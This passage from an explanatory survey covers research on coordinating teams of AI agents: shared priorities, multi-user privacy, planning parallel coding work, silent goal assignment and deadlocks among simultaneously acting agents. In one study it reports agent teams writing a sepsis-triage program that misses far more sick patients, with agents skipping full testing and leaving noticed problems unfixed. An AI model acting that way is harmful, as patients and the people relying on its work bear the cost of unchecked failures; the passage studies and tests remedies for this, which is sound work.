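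In the software setting, agents achieved 97% of the best possible result with both models once they learned the release manager's order of priority and a lead announced which change to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

In the clinic, the researchers told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5.

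The coordinators in these comparisons did not have the extra instructions, so the results don't show that separate agents do better when both arrangements get the same help. They do suggest that much of the teams' disadvantage came from not knowing, or not following, the group's priorities. The researchers set those priorities in these experiments, but two rival companies sharing a van may not agree on whose deliveries matter more.

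The companies may also refuse to give a common coordinator their private information. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most current systems are designed to satisfy one main user. Their test, *Muses-Bench*, required models to follow instructions from users with different levels of authority, keep some users' information from others, and arrange meetings. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6%, and no model scored above 64.8% on arranging meetings. Grok 3 Mini scored 99.6% for privacy but only 60.1% for usefulness. These models are now old, but any coordinator must still balance protecting one user's secrets against helping another.

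### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Even agents with the same principal may have to settle a conflict between two of its goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14, so any program that stayed within it would miss at least half the cases.

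A single agent generally favoured catching sepsis over saving money. The researchers compared it with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all built on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

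Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on this task but was unreliable overall, as was having agents review each other's work. When the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, the results were good with three of the five models. Having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work helped only modestly and inconsistently. With both a lead and a specification, the teams' programs were about as safe as a single agent's for every model.

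To find out why teams did worse, the researchers used a language model to annotate the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. When they controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The safety lead made all three behaviours more common, but the specification did not. The researchers think the specification made the programmers more cautious instead.

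A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a less clear result. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of it. The combined remedy was again the most reliable, but it left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind.

All the models were Claude models. The researchers also took a single agent's choice as the standard, although the hospital's budget was a stated goal too. A safety lead settles the conflict because it has the authority to favour one goal. That suits a hospital that has decided it cares more about catching sepsis than about its budget, but the lead can't make that decision for the hospital.

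### Planning the work before agents start

If researchers know where agents are likely to clash, they can arrange the work so that fewer conflicts arise. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built a planner for this and a benchmark, NP-Bench, to test it. For each job, the planner needs a list of the files the agent will change and the parts of other agents' code it will rely on. It then does the following:

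1. If one job changes code that another relies on, it schedules the first to merge before the second.
2. It makes the first job that needs a file that file's owner, and tells agents with other jobs to put their changes elsewhere.
3. It lets jobs run at the same time if they have no files in common.

If the lists are accurate and the agents obey the plan, no two agents working at the same time can edit the same file. Muku acknowledges that this is true by definition, so the experiments mainly test whether agents obey the plan.

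In nine simulated scenarios, agents produced working merged code once without any coordination, four times when they were warned that a teammate's changes affected their work, and all nine times when they followed a plan. Warnings worked when one agent acted after another, but came too late when agents edited at the same time.

Muku then ran real agents. One had to change an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another wrote code that used the field. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in all 15 trials with a plan, but in none of the 15 with a warning or no coordination. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five trials with a plan and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five, but neither succeeded without a plan.

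This is weaker evidence for planning than it seems. The plan gave the second agent the exact change to the field, whereas the warning indicated only that a teammate might be editing something. A single message giving the new name and unit might have worked just as well. Muku acknowledges that the live test can't separate the effect of the plan's timing from that of its details.

The planner also relied on lists that Muku had written by hand. On a real project, someone would have to work out in advance what each agent will touch, and unexpected conflicts often arise because nobody has done this. In a separate five-trial test, every agent stayed out of the file it had been told to avoid. This is encouraging, but the test covered only a simple case.

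### Agreeing without discussing it

Agents can sometimes all work out the same answer with hardly any messages. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, robots on a grid each had to reach a different goal, and the group's task was to have the last robot arrive as early as possible. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each privately named the robot that should have it.

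In one example, both robots prefer goal G to goal H:

| Robot | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 5 |
| R2 | 4 | 8 |

The robots finish sooner if R2 takes G, even though R1 is closer to it. R1 then reaches H in 5 steps, by which time R2 has also finished. If R1 took G, R2 would need 8 steps to reach H. Both should therefore name R2.

The researchers turned this into a game in which both robots receive the same payoff, which is minus the time the last one takes. They added a penalty of 6 if both claim the goal and 3 if neither does:

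| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 names R1** | −8 | −10 |
| **R1 names R2** | −11 | −5 |

If each robot names itself, for example, the payoff is −(6 + 4) = −10, because the longer of their two routes to G takes 4 steps. The robots do best if both name R2. If they disagree, they wait one step and choose again. If they still disagree, the system picks one at random.

Most of the seven language models usually agreed at the first attempt, and the two Gemma 4 models did so in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts. The researchers compared this with a fixed rule that always gives the goal to the robot with the lowest number. That rule never causes disagreement, but in the example it gives G to R1 and the robots take 8 steps. With every model, robots that chose for themselves finished sooner on average than those under the fixed rule. With the Gemma 4 models they took about 13.8 steps,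 compared with 14.4 and 14.1 under the rule and 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

The test conditions favoured silent agreement. The robots ran on identical copies of one model and knew it, and they all had the full table of distances and the same goal. The pharmacy and parcel agents could not use this method if they had different owners or didn't know each other's deadlines.

Identical agents can also be at a disadvantage when they need to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents used one resource and at least two used another. Giving each agent in a group a different random number made the group's choices more varied. In one set of trials, nine of the 24 groups then completed all eight jobs, although the total number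 of requests for the first resource hardly changed.

### When everyone acts at once

Agents that act at the same time may need to talk more, because one exchange can leave them as badly coordinated as before. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied this in *DPBench* with a classic computing problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, none can get a second. This is a *deadlock*, in which every agent waits for something another is holding.

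When the philosophers acted simultaneously without talking, the share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%. The researchers then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Arrangement | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
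| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| No messages, but a rule about which fork to take first | 0% |

One round wasn't enough because all the philosophers announced their intentions at the same time and then had to act. With three rounds, they could respond to one another and change their plans. They then did what they said they would 76% of the time.

The rule worked as well as three rounds of talk. It told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, so one of them has to wait while another fork stays free. The philosophers also ate more often under the rule, at 0.73 meals per time step compared with 0.56 after three rounds of messages, and the conversation took four to five times as many model calls. But the rule works only because somebody understood the problem beforehand. Conversation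 may be more useful when agents face a conflict that nobody has planned for.

The detailed comparison covers one old model, with 20 to 30 runs for each arrangement. Taking turns, which had worked well for coding agents, ended deadlock for most models. However, Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs, mostly because its agents kept waiting.

Agents can also save conversation for the cases that need it. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' plans before they act. It predicts whether enough capable agents will be in the right place at the right time with what they need. If a plan looks likely to fail, the system starts a conversation among the agents involved and tells them what the problem is. They can bring in others if necessary. This improved success in two simulated environments, although the repairs still took extra messages and decisions.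 The method depends on predicting failures correctly, since agents won't discuss a conflict the system misses.
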